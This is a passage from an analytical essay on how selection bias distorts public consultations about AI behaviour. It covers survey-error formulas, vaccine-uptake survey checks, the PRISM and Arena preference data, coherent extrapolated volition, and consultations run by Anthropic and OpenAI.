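Meng expects the correlation to be fairly stable across similar studies. If it is fixed, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of the population, a pattern he calls the law of large populations. He tests this across the states, where the pattern implies a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and for Trump's vote he finds 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09. This is good evidence of a systematic bias, but weaker evidence that the correlation is the quantity to hold fixed, because a constant participation ratio would produce the same slope if the survey reached about the same share of voters in each state.

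The difference matters for the kind of question the agency asked. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The factor √((1 − f)/f) is 0.5 for the records and nearly 13 for the survey, so the records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large. He concludes that the records are probably more trustworthy if similar behaviour determines who appears in each. But suppose supporters are 20% likelier both to appear in the records and to answer the survey. The correlation for the records is then exactly large enough to cancel their advantage, and both sources show 54.5% support when the true figure is 50%.

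The participation ratio isn't fixed either. A consultation that recruits nearly everyone must include most of the reluctant people. If supporters are 20% likelier to take part, every supporter has joined by the time 92% of the population has. Only opponents are then left to recruit, so further recruitment lowers the ratio. At lower levels of participation, persuading people who declined the first invitation might also lower it, but there is no reason to expect that from sending ten times as many invitations of the same kind.

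In the two-group world, where true support is 46%, supporters need to be only about 17% more likely than opponents to take part for the consultation to show majority support.

### Errors from the mix of groups

An organiser rarely knows how likely supporters are to take part, but may know which groups are over-represented. Let A make up a share a of the population and a share s of the participants, and let the participants from each group be typical of it. Support is pA in group A and pB in group B. The sample finds s × pA + (1 − s) × pB, the truth is a × pA + (1 − a) × pB, and subtracting one from the other gives

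error = (s − a) × (pA − pB)

The error is A's excess share among the participants times the difference between the groups. For the two-group consultation, that is

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18

That accounts for the whole gap between 46% and 64%. The consultation would find a false majority if A supplied more than a third of the participants, which would require A's members to be a little more than twice as likely to take part as B's. In the example they are sixteen times as likely, but supporters are only about twice as likely to take part as opponents because both groups contain people on both sides.

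A sixteenfold difference in the chance of being asked is easy to imagine when one group uses a chatbot every day and the other has never heard of it. But if the two groups differed by only 3 points on the policy, the same consultation would be off by 1.8 points.

The formula leaves out any bias within the groups. Suppose an organiser notices the imbalance and sets quotas, so that A supplies 20% of the participants and B 80%. If the members of B who volunteer are friendlier to the policy than B as a whole, say 45% in favour instead of 40%, the consultation finds

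0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50

The mix of groups is now perfect, but the result is still 4 points too high. With any number of groups, the total error is the error from the mix plus the average bias within groups, weighted by each group's share of the participants. Comparing the participants with census figures can reveal a wrong mix but not bias within groups.

### When a lopsided sample gets the right answer

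Selection bias doesn't distort the result on a question if people's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to their answer. A consultation run inside a chatbot probably exaggerates how much people like AI, but it could be fairly accurate about whether they want to keep changing the clocks twice a year. If supporters in one group and opponents in another are both especially keen to take part, their biases may also happen to cancel in the overall result.

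The election survey shows that the same sample can be about right on average for one answer and badly wrong for another. The correlation for supporting Hillary Clinton was close to zero on average, while the one for Trump was almost always negative. These correlations can differ because respondents could also be undecided or choose a third party. Even for Clinton, the survey was still wrong in individual states. It overestimated her share in Republican states and underestimated it in Democratic ones, and Meng's ordinary 95% intervals for her included the true result in only 26 of 51 cases.

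A consultation that is accurate on one question can therefore be wrong on another. Its respondents might match the census on age and the last election on party, but still give a misleading picture of public opinion on assisted dying. An AI that infers people's views on thousands of unasked questions would face a different bias on each, and nearly all of those questions will have no official count that could reveal the bias.

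### Three surveys of the same fact

Covid-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, compiled a count of the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) used this count to check three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine.

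| Survey | Whom it could reach | Answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known mobile number or email address | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% margins included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC figure. In April, when about half of adults had received a first dose, Bradley and colleagues estimated the Facebook survey's effective sample size at under 10, which implies an error of at least 16 points. If selection caused all of that error, vaccinated people were roughly twice as likely to take part as unvaccinated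 people, much like supporters and opponents in the two-group world.

The Facebook survey did use a lottery, since Facebook invited a random selection of its active users. But people outside Facebook had no chance of being invited, and those who were invited chose whether to take part. An AI company that sends random invitations to its users would have the same two problems.

Some of the error came from the sample's mix of education levels. Americans with no education beyond high school made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after the survey adjusted for age and gender, and they were less often vaccinated than college graduates. Applying the group formula to the Census survey's vaccination rates at each level of education suggests that the wrong mix added about 3 points to the Facebook survey's error, which totaled 11 points in late March. The Census survey adjusted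 for education and race, but its error still reached 14 points. Either its participants differed from other people of the same education and race, or some of them answered wrongly. Bradley and colleagues suspect that party politics and rural residence contributed to the errors, and neither of the two big surveys adjusted for them.

How the surveys recruited people seems to have mattered more than how the results were adjusted. When the researchers adjusted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey only for age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method, its error rose from 1 point to 2. The Facebook survey's error was still 9 points larger. The Axios-Ipsos organisers had lent tablets to panel members without internet access, and leaving out the 21 people in this offline group raised the estimate by half a point.

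The Facebook survey's designers had warned that it was better suited to comparisons than to estimating totals, but its bias also distorted comparisons between states and months. The bias would have cancelled out only if it had been constant. In March, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though this rose to 0.78 by May. Both big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their data defect correlations grew over the spring, but Bradley and colleagues point out that people's habits of answering surveys needn't have changed. As vaccination came to depend on choice rather than eligibility, it may have become more closely related to who answers surveys.

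Selection may not explain the whole error. The CDC's count had delays and gaps, although the overall picture held when the researchers allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in it. They calculated the correlation from the total error, so it also includes the effect of people who misremembered or wrongly claimed to be vaccinated. Being small doesn't make a survey accurate either. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure.

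Similar checks elsewhere found errors at least as large. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with the official vaccination register over four months of 2021. The survey with a median of 25,000 participants overestimated uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, and the one with a median of 2,700 by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 surveys of adults under 60. Their errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points. Most of the early surveys were slightly too low, but most of the statistically clear errors across all 34 were overestimates. Adjusting the later surveys upwards because the early ones were too low would have made many of them less accurate.

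### Who gets to pick the model?

Vaccination is a fact about a person rather than a preference. The nearest test for preferences about AI comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which collected people's ratings of language models' answers. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

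The dataset includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers used these to simulate a few people choosing for many. They drew a small group at random, picked the model its members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone in the sample. They repeated this many times for seven kinds of group: representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and groups of 100 containing only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

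One kind of group counts as better than another if, for every level of satisfaction, it is at least as likely to choose a model that reaches that level. By this standard, smaller representative groups did worse than larger ones, as expected from sampling error. In the American sample, groups of 100 men did worse for the whole population than representative groups of 100 people. Groups drawn from one part of the population also tended to choose models that suited people outside that part less well.

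Representative sampling may not give the best result for the population as a whole. A hundred white Americans seemed to choose slightly better overall than a representative hundred, but their choices left non-white Americans worse off. White people are the majority in the sample, so their satisfaction has the most weight in the average. Perhaps a hundred of them also identified the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed hundred could. Either way, an average over everyone may not show that a minority lost out.

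No choice of participants could have satisfied everybody. Even the model that most often ranked first in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others. This limits what better sampling can achieve if everyone has to use the same model. It also means that some selection errors do little harm, since replacing one model that most people wouldn't choose with another may change average satisfaction only slightly.

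In the simulation, the people who choose and the people who live with the choice all come from the same few hundred Prolific users. It therefore shows only what happens when a group is unrepresentative of that panel. If the panel itself is unlike the country, every figure could be wrong, and the simulation would give no sign of it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the full dataset still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

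Rankings in the full dataset also varied with participants' location. Compared with the overall order, one model ranked four places lower among Americans, another seven lower in Asia, and a third seven higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since even random groups of 100 produced noticeably different rankings. People in different places may also have discussed different topics, and some models handled controversial subjects much better than everyday requests.

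### Later tests on AI ratings

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the big data paradox with PRISM's ratings. They treated all 68,371 rated answers as the population, so they knew the true average satisfaction. Then they drew samples in which answers that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as answers they had chosen. This imitates a company that mostly reviews conversations after a complaint. Participants had given the chosen answers 81.7 points on average and the rejected ones 54.1.

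With 5% of the ratings in the sample, the data defect correlation was only about 0.03 in size. If participants chose one answer in each of the dataset's 27,172 exchanges, chosen answers make up about 40% of the population but only 26% of such a sample. By the group formula, average satisfaction would then come out nearly 4 points too low. Kawano and colleagues found that the bias persisted as they enlarged the samples, while intervals meant to include the true value 95% of the time did so less and less often. They selected answers rather than people, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how biased the pool of people who rate AI is.

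Two analyses from 2026 looked at the people instead. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models in pairs, over conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. A company that consulted only young Americans would have picked it, whereas the census-adjusted ranking of the whole sample puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to carefully chosen participants and so has a commercial interest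 in this kind of result, though they have released the data for others to check.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) examines votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to a question they ask. Several of the top models moved by 5 to 14 places on average when only votes from one language family were counted. Grok 4, among the top five overall, fell to 52nd in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because random subsets of the votes produced much smaller differences. But people who write in different languages may ask for different things, and models may be worse in some languages, so a low rank needn't mean that the speakers have different values.

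These comparisons show that the difference between groups, which is one half of the group formula, is often large enough to change which model wins. The other half is how far the mix of voters differs from the population's, which a website can't work out without knowing who its visitors are. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) cautions that positions on the site's leaderboard are only indicative because they reflect who uses the service and who chooses to vote.

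## Do people differ enough for it to matter who is asked?

If everyone wanted the same thing, the AI could learn it from any one person. If nearly everyone agreed, consulting only some people would be almost as safe. A consultation can find the wrong majority only if people on the smaller side are more likely to take part, by a factor greater than the ratio between the two sides. That ratio is only 1.17 in the two-group world, but it is 4 when people split 80 to 20 and 19 when they split 95 to 5.

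A small or skewed sample might be good enough if people already agree on most things that matter. It might also work if they would agree after enough thought and the AI could predict what they would conclude.

### The case that a few people are enough

The main arguments for this come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argues from evolution that all human minds have nearly the same design. A complex mental faculty depends on many genes working together. If it needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each of them independently of the others, only one person in a million has all six, so the genes rarely help anyone and natural selection barely favours them. A complex faculty can therefore evolve only gene by gene, with each gene spreading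 to almost everyone before the next one that depends on it becomes useful. By the time the faculty is complete, nearly the whole species has it.

That leaves room for minor variation, and for differences between the sexes where selection has pushed them in opposite directions. Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits so common that anthropologists no longer report them, such as telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous.

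This suggests that an AI could learn about human nature from any participant, but not that it could learn what people in general believe. One commenter on the essay objected that people still vary enormously by human standards, and that the traits everyone shares can't settle a moral dispute because both sides have them. For example, two people with the same capacity for loyalty can be loyal to rival countries. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky apparently conceded that his principle doesn't cover the ideas people pass on to each other. Most of what an AI would need to ask about, such as laws, religion and how to share wealth, depends heavily on those ideas.

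Shared psychology would matter more if it led people to the same conclusions once they had thought hard enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on such conclusions. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Giving him box A would not help him, because the diamond is in box B and he would have asked for that box if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this correction to humanity. It is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

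Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes come from factual mistakes, like Fred's, and others from poor reasoning that more time would correct. Some come from impulses that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his idealised self would reject the wish. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, because each side in a feud wants the other to lose, whereas the wishes of people who want everyone to do well add up.

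Yudkowsky thought the AI might manage without much detail about individuals, though he didn't propose interviewing a sample. It would estimate the wishes of a population, and he imagined it concluding with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. A random sample of about 2,700 people would give that precision for an ordinary yes-or-no question. For idealised wishes, the AI would also have to predict correctly how each of those people would change their mind. If its predictions were all wrong in the same direction, consulting more people wouldn't correct them.

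### Whose wishes should the AI start from?

If everyone's idealised wishes converged, it wouldn't matter whose minds the AI started from. Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted it to start from everyone alive, mainly for the sake of fairness and peace. He imagines terrorists who are programming a powerful AI and want to avoid a terrible mistake. They ask what advice they would give an enemy in the same position. They couldn't persuade the enemy to consult only the terrorists' side, so the best advice they could offer would be to include everyone. By the same reasoning, they should include everyone themselves.

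He considered starting with only the wisest and kindest people but rejected the idea. Someone would first have to choose those people, and if the programmers did, they would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the wisest people aren't wise enough yet, the AI has to extrapolate what they would want after further growth, and it could do the same for everyone.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the group whose wishes the AI starts from the extrapolation base. One option he describes is to start with all adults alive when the AI is created and let their idealised wishes determine whether to include anyone else. He suggests that the exact boundary may not matter much because there are relatively few borderline cases. That argument is less convincing for children, because there are so many of them. He also warns that people inside the base might benefit more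 than those outside it. If the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, a few ungenerous members could block protection for animals or digital minds.

Letting the starting group decide whom to add could also justify starting with very few people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky has annotated, argues against including animals on the ground that people's idealised wishes would give them a say if they deserve one. It acknowledges that the same argument would allow the AI to start from only the people who built it, who could rely on their idealised selves to include the rest of humanity if that were right. Arbital's reason for including everyone alive is that other people are part of the political process and could object to being left out. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people might settle on without fighting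 over it first.

An AI that interviewed only a sample could use the same defence, that the participants' idealised wishes would take care of everyone else. This would protect the people it never consulted only if the participants were generous. Yudkowsky worried that people might not be generous enough even if all of humanity were included. If only 20% of people cared about being kind, the other 80% might vote to take away that minority's say. He considered this a real possibility, but thought programmers would defeat the purpose of the process if they adjusted it to get the result they preferred.

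Arbital goes further and gives the project's contributors a special role. Suppose 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, accept a world in which people could own artificial minds as slaves. The AI would first work out everyone's idealised wishes, then check whether the contributors, also idealised, would find the result too horrible to allow. If so, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors could only accept or reject the outcome, not edit it. This check is useful only if their idealised wishes might differ from everyone else's, so including it means accepting that people's idealised wishes may not converge.

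A commenter on Arbital's page disputes that counting all living people equally is an obvious compromise. Someone rich might prefer to weight people by their current influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weighting also might not prevent a conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

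### Would people converge?

Convergence is a hypothesis about minds that nobody can observe, and the reasons for it are only suggestive. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky himself accepts that the process might find nothing that humanity wants in this sense.

Arbital says the AI should leave a matter alone where people's idealised wishes conflict. Nearly everyone would want the AI not to kill them, even if they disagree about pizza toppings. Leaving the matter alone works well for toppings because each person can have their own, but a country has to have some law on abortion, and keeping the existing one also favours one side.

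Better information can remove a disagreement, but it can also expose one. In the two-group world, suppose that half of the policy's supporters in B favour it only because they don't know what it costs. Once they find out, support in B falls from 40% to 20%, while the members of A can afford it and stay at 70%. True support is now 30%, but the lopsided consultation finds 60%:

- the world: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30
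- the consultation: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

The error has grown from 18 points to 30 because everyone is better informed. If the facts had raised support in B to 70%, any mix of participants would have given the right answer. Which of these happens depends on whether the two groups disagree about the facts or about what they ultimately want.

The AI could look for more agreement by extrapolating further, to what people would want after decades of learning. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present self and their extrapolated wishes "distance", measured by how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person today. Agreement that appears only at a great distance may therefore be on something nobody alive would recognise as their own view. He would also let the AI try a small number of plausible definitions of "want" to find one that produces agreement, as long as it doesn't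 force agreement where none exists. But agreement is weaker evidence that people share the same ends if the definition was chosen partly because it produces agreement. Arbital warns against a dozen attempts, because the version that passed would probably be the first one whose flaws were hidden.

The way the AI combines people's wishes can make it matter even more who is asked. Under CEV, strong wishes count for more than weak ones, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. If the sample leaves out most of that 10%, the AI reaches the opposite conclusion.

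Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an extreme case in which a few people could matter a great deal. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if the talks fail, a lottery picks one person to decide everything. An ordinary person's choice is worth 1 to everyone else, but 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and their choice would be worth −100. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand control of the entire future in exchange for not doing harm. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason not to use the lottery rule. A random sample of 100 people would often include none of the 1%, so two equally well-drawn samples could lead to completely different futures.

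### How much people differ across cultures

Researchers can measure how much people differ now, although they can't observe idealised wishes. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan (2010) criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about all humans from samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They compared the available studies across societies and found that WEIRD participants were often unusual, on matters ranging from visual illusions to fairness.

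Part of their evidence came from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In experiments across 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. Unlike the purely selfish players of economic theory, people in every society cared about something besides money, but they differed on how much to give up for it.

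Later work suggests that this criticism doesn't apply equally to every kind of finding. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological studies with more than 15,000 participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings held up, and results differed little between more and less WEIRD samples. This supports the idea of a shared psychology, but most of the studies tested whether changing the situation, such as by rewording a question, changes people's responses. Rewording a question could raise support for a policy by ten points in two countries even if support started at 30% in one and 60% in the other. To learn what people prefer, an AI would need to know those starting levels.

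Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Data from the site trained the voting system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors most strongly favoured saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones.

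The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The researchers grouped countries by their average answers and found three broad clusters: a Western one, an Eastern one that included Japan and Indonesia, and a Southern one made up largely of Latin American countries. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. Such differences matter whenever two aims conflict. Two people may agree that it is better to save the young and better to save more lives, but disagree about whether a car should hit one child or two elderly people, because one of them cares more about age.

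Anyone could visit the website, but most visitors were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Each country's average therefore describes the people there who found the site and wanted to play. Young, educated internet users in different countries may be more alike than the countries' populations as a whole. If so, the clusters understate the real differences. The bias could also go the other way in some countries, and we can't tell its direction from the data, even with 40 million decisions.

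### What people ask of AI

A more recent paper, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), examined 1,500 open-ended answers from the PRISM survey. The survey asked participants to imagine they were instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. A researcher read each answer and recorded which of about 50 values the participant requested or rejected.

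Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Friendliness and support came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness, both at 22%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that half of people don't care whether an AI tells the truth. Participants wrote about 40 words on average, and the survey didn't ask them about each value in turn. They may have left out things they took for granted. Counting opponents gives a better idea of how much people disagree, although silence doesn't prove agreement either:

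| What the AI should do or be | Asked for it | Mixed | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-like | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Restricted by guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Try to influence users, or show bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

No participant asked for an AI that was inaccurate or useless, so almost any sample of participants would have given the AI the right general direction on accuracy and usefulness.

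The agreement weakened when people explained what they meant. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted it to follow expert consensus or cite reliable sources. Some asked it to admit when it was unsure. Others wanted it to tell them unpopular or politically incorrect truths, which could conflict with deferring to experts. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, similarly puts factual truth, honesty and admitting uncertainty into separate clusters of preferences.

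People in different countries can also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier project in which people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the AI's output, while the Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. An AI that recorded only the word "accessible" would have missed this difference.

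People who ask for truth may also disagree about which answers are true. The researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that contained factual claims. Nine of those answers had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate answers about the safety of Covid vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows how an AI could learn to be less truthful from the choices of people who sincerely want the truth.

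Participants disagreed more openly about human-likeness and guardrails. Some wanted an AI that offered emotional support and sounded like a person, and one wanted it to create the illusion of empathy. Others found this creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Supporters of guardrails wanted to prevent harm, while opponents considered them censorship. Evidence of how much harm guardrails prevent might settle part of this dispute, but people would still have to decide how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in harm.

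These counts are approximate. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Few participants lived in the Global South, where people might differ more or disagree about aims that nobody in this sample questioned.

### Which disagreements bias a consultation?

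Even a deep disagreement biases the result only if one side is more likely to take part. This is likely to happen with attitudes to AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which men, younger people and more educated people had more positive attitudes to AI, with national culture playing a secondary role. These groups may also be more willing to spend two hours talking to a chatbot.

People who find a human-like AI creepy have a good reason to decline an interview with one, so consulting people this way could underrepresent their views on whether AI should be human-like. Of the 207 participants who took a clear side, 63% wanted the AI to be human-like. If the population were split the same way, and opponents were half as likely as supporters to accept the interview, 78% of those interviewed would be in favour.

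Differences between demographic groups may have much smaller effects. Men in the PRISM survey were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness and support. By the group formula, a consultation with 55% men instead of 50% would understate the share who want this by only 0.6 points, and one made up entirely of men would understate it by about 6. Participants from Latin America were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The region has about 8% of the world's people, so leaving it out would raise the overall figure by about one point. An organiser who looked only at the total would have little reason to suspect that an entire region was missing. The researchers looked for such patterns without predicting any beforehand, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

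## Whom have AI developers consulted, and whom did they miss?

The best-known consultations on how AI should behave recruited either users of one product or people who had signed up to answer online surveys. The number of participants ranged from about a thousand to more than eighty thousand, but all of them already used the internet.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the consultation that most resembles the interview proposal. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that asks a set list of questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

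The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already taken a step in that direction, and how it might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers by each person's main hope and by every worry they mentioned. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Personal growth and help with managing daily life followed, at about 14% each. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by its effect on jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

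If these people had been a random sample of humanity, the margin of error would be about ±0.35 points. But taking part required a Claude account, and account holders are spread very unevenly around the world. The table sets Anthropic's rounded regional counts against population shares from UN estimates:

| Region | Interviews | Share of interviews | Share of humanity | Interviews per million people |
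|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% | 5% | 59 |
| Europe | 24,000 | 30% | 9% | 32 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% | 8% | 12 |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 12% | 20% | 6 |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% | 24% | 2.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 2.5% | 15% | 1.6 |

A North American was about 24 times as likely to take part as a South Asian, and nearly 40 times as likely as someone in Sub-Saharan Africa. Both gaps are larger than the sixteenfold imbalance in the two-group world.

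The uneven regional mix of interviews had little effect on the main results. Claude rated 67% of the interviews as positive about AI overall, ranging from 64% in Western Europe to 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Weighting each region by population would raise the total to only about 70% and lower the share worried about jobs and the economy from 22% to about 21%.

But Claude users may differ from their neighbours. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian interviews must come largely from places such as Japan and South Korea, and the calculation above treats their users as representative of 1.4 billion Chinese people. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a survey of 37 countries by the polling company Gallup, which asked people in China directly. Optimism outweighed concern overall, but people in Western countries were very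 worried. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that over 90% of the Chinese respondents expected AI mostly to make daily life better.

In the United States, only 36% of Gallup's respondents saw AI as mostly helpful rather than harmful, while about 65% of Anthropic's North American interviewees were positive. Some of that 29-point gap must come from measuring attitudes differently, because Gallup asked people for their overall view while Claude judged the tone of a whole conversation. Even so, who takes part within a country probably distorts the result far more than the mix of regions does.

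Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found AI worth using, and that asking about hopes before worries may have encouraged positive answers. The day after publication, it corrected a sentence that said 67% of "people" view AI positively, changing "people" to "interviewees". The company says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but the uses it describes are mainly more research, including a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time.

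### Rules from a thousand people

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults which principles an AI should follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants roughly matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened them for familiarity with AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote.

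The organisers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, a set of written principles that a model learns to follow during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's constitution and compared it with a model trained on its own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

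Screening for familiarity with AI makes the answers better informed, but it also excludes people whose views may be unusual. A worldwide consultation with the same rule would exclude many more of them. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that 9% of adults in the median high-income country had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 28% in the median middle-income country.

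OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's existing Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They all had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and gave reasons for the rankings. Participants didn't review the Model Spec itself.

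OpenAI had a language model rank answers by how well they fit the text of its Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec itself matched people's views. The ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so where the text was vague, it may have favoured the kind of answer people usually like.

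The participants did not help turn their rankings into rules. Researchers, and separately a language model, looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed some and set the rest aside. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. They were least likely to adopt changes to the most fundamental rules.

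That may be a sensible way to write safety rules, but it means the participants only advised OpenAI. OpenAI says people may not accept the process as legitimate, partly because its automated steps are hard to interpret. It also lists the small sample, the English requirement and its own choice of prompts as limitations, and acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

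### Seventeen people per question

The same participants also helped create a dataset of reasons, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, they rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The project involved about a thousand people, but it had almost as many prompts, and on average only about 17 participants considered each one. That is fewer than one participant per country, since there were 19 countries. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be ±24 points, and a group that makes up 10% of the population would have a one-in-six chance of being left out entirely.

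The researchers released the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one person wants the answer to include the Islamic context, while another wants it to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version leaves out both criteria but keeps one that requires the answer to cover the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

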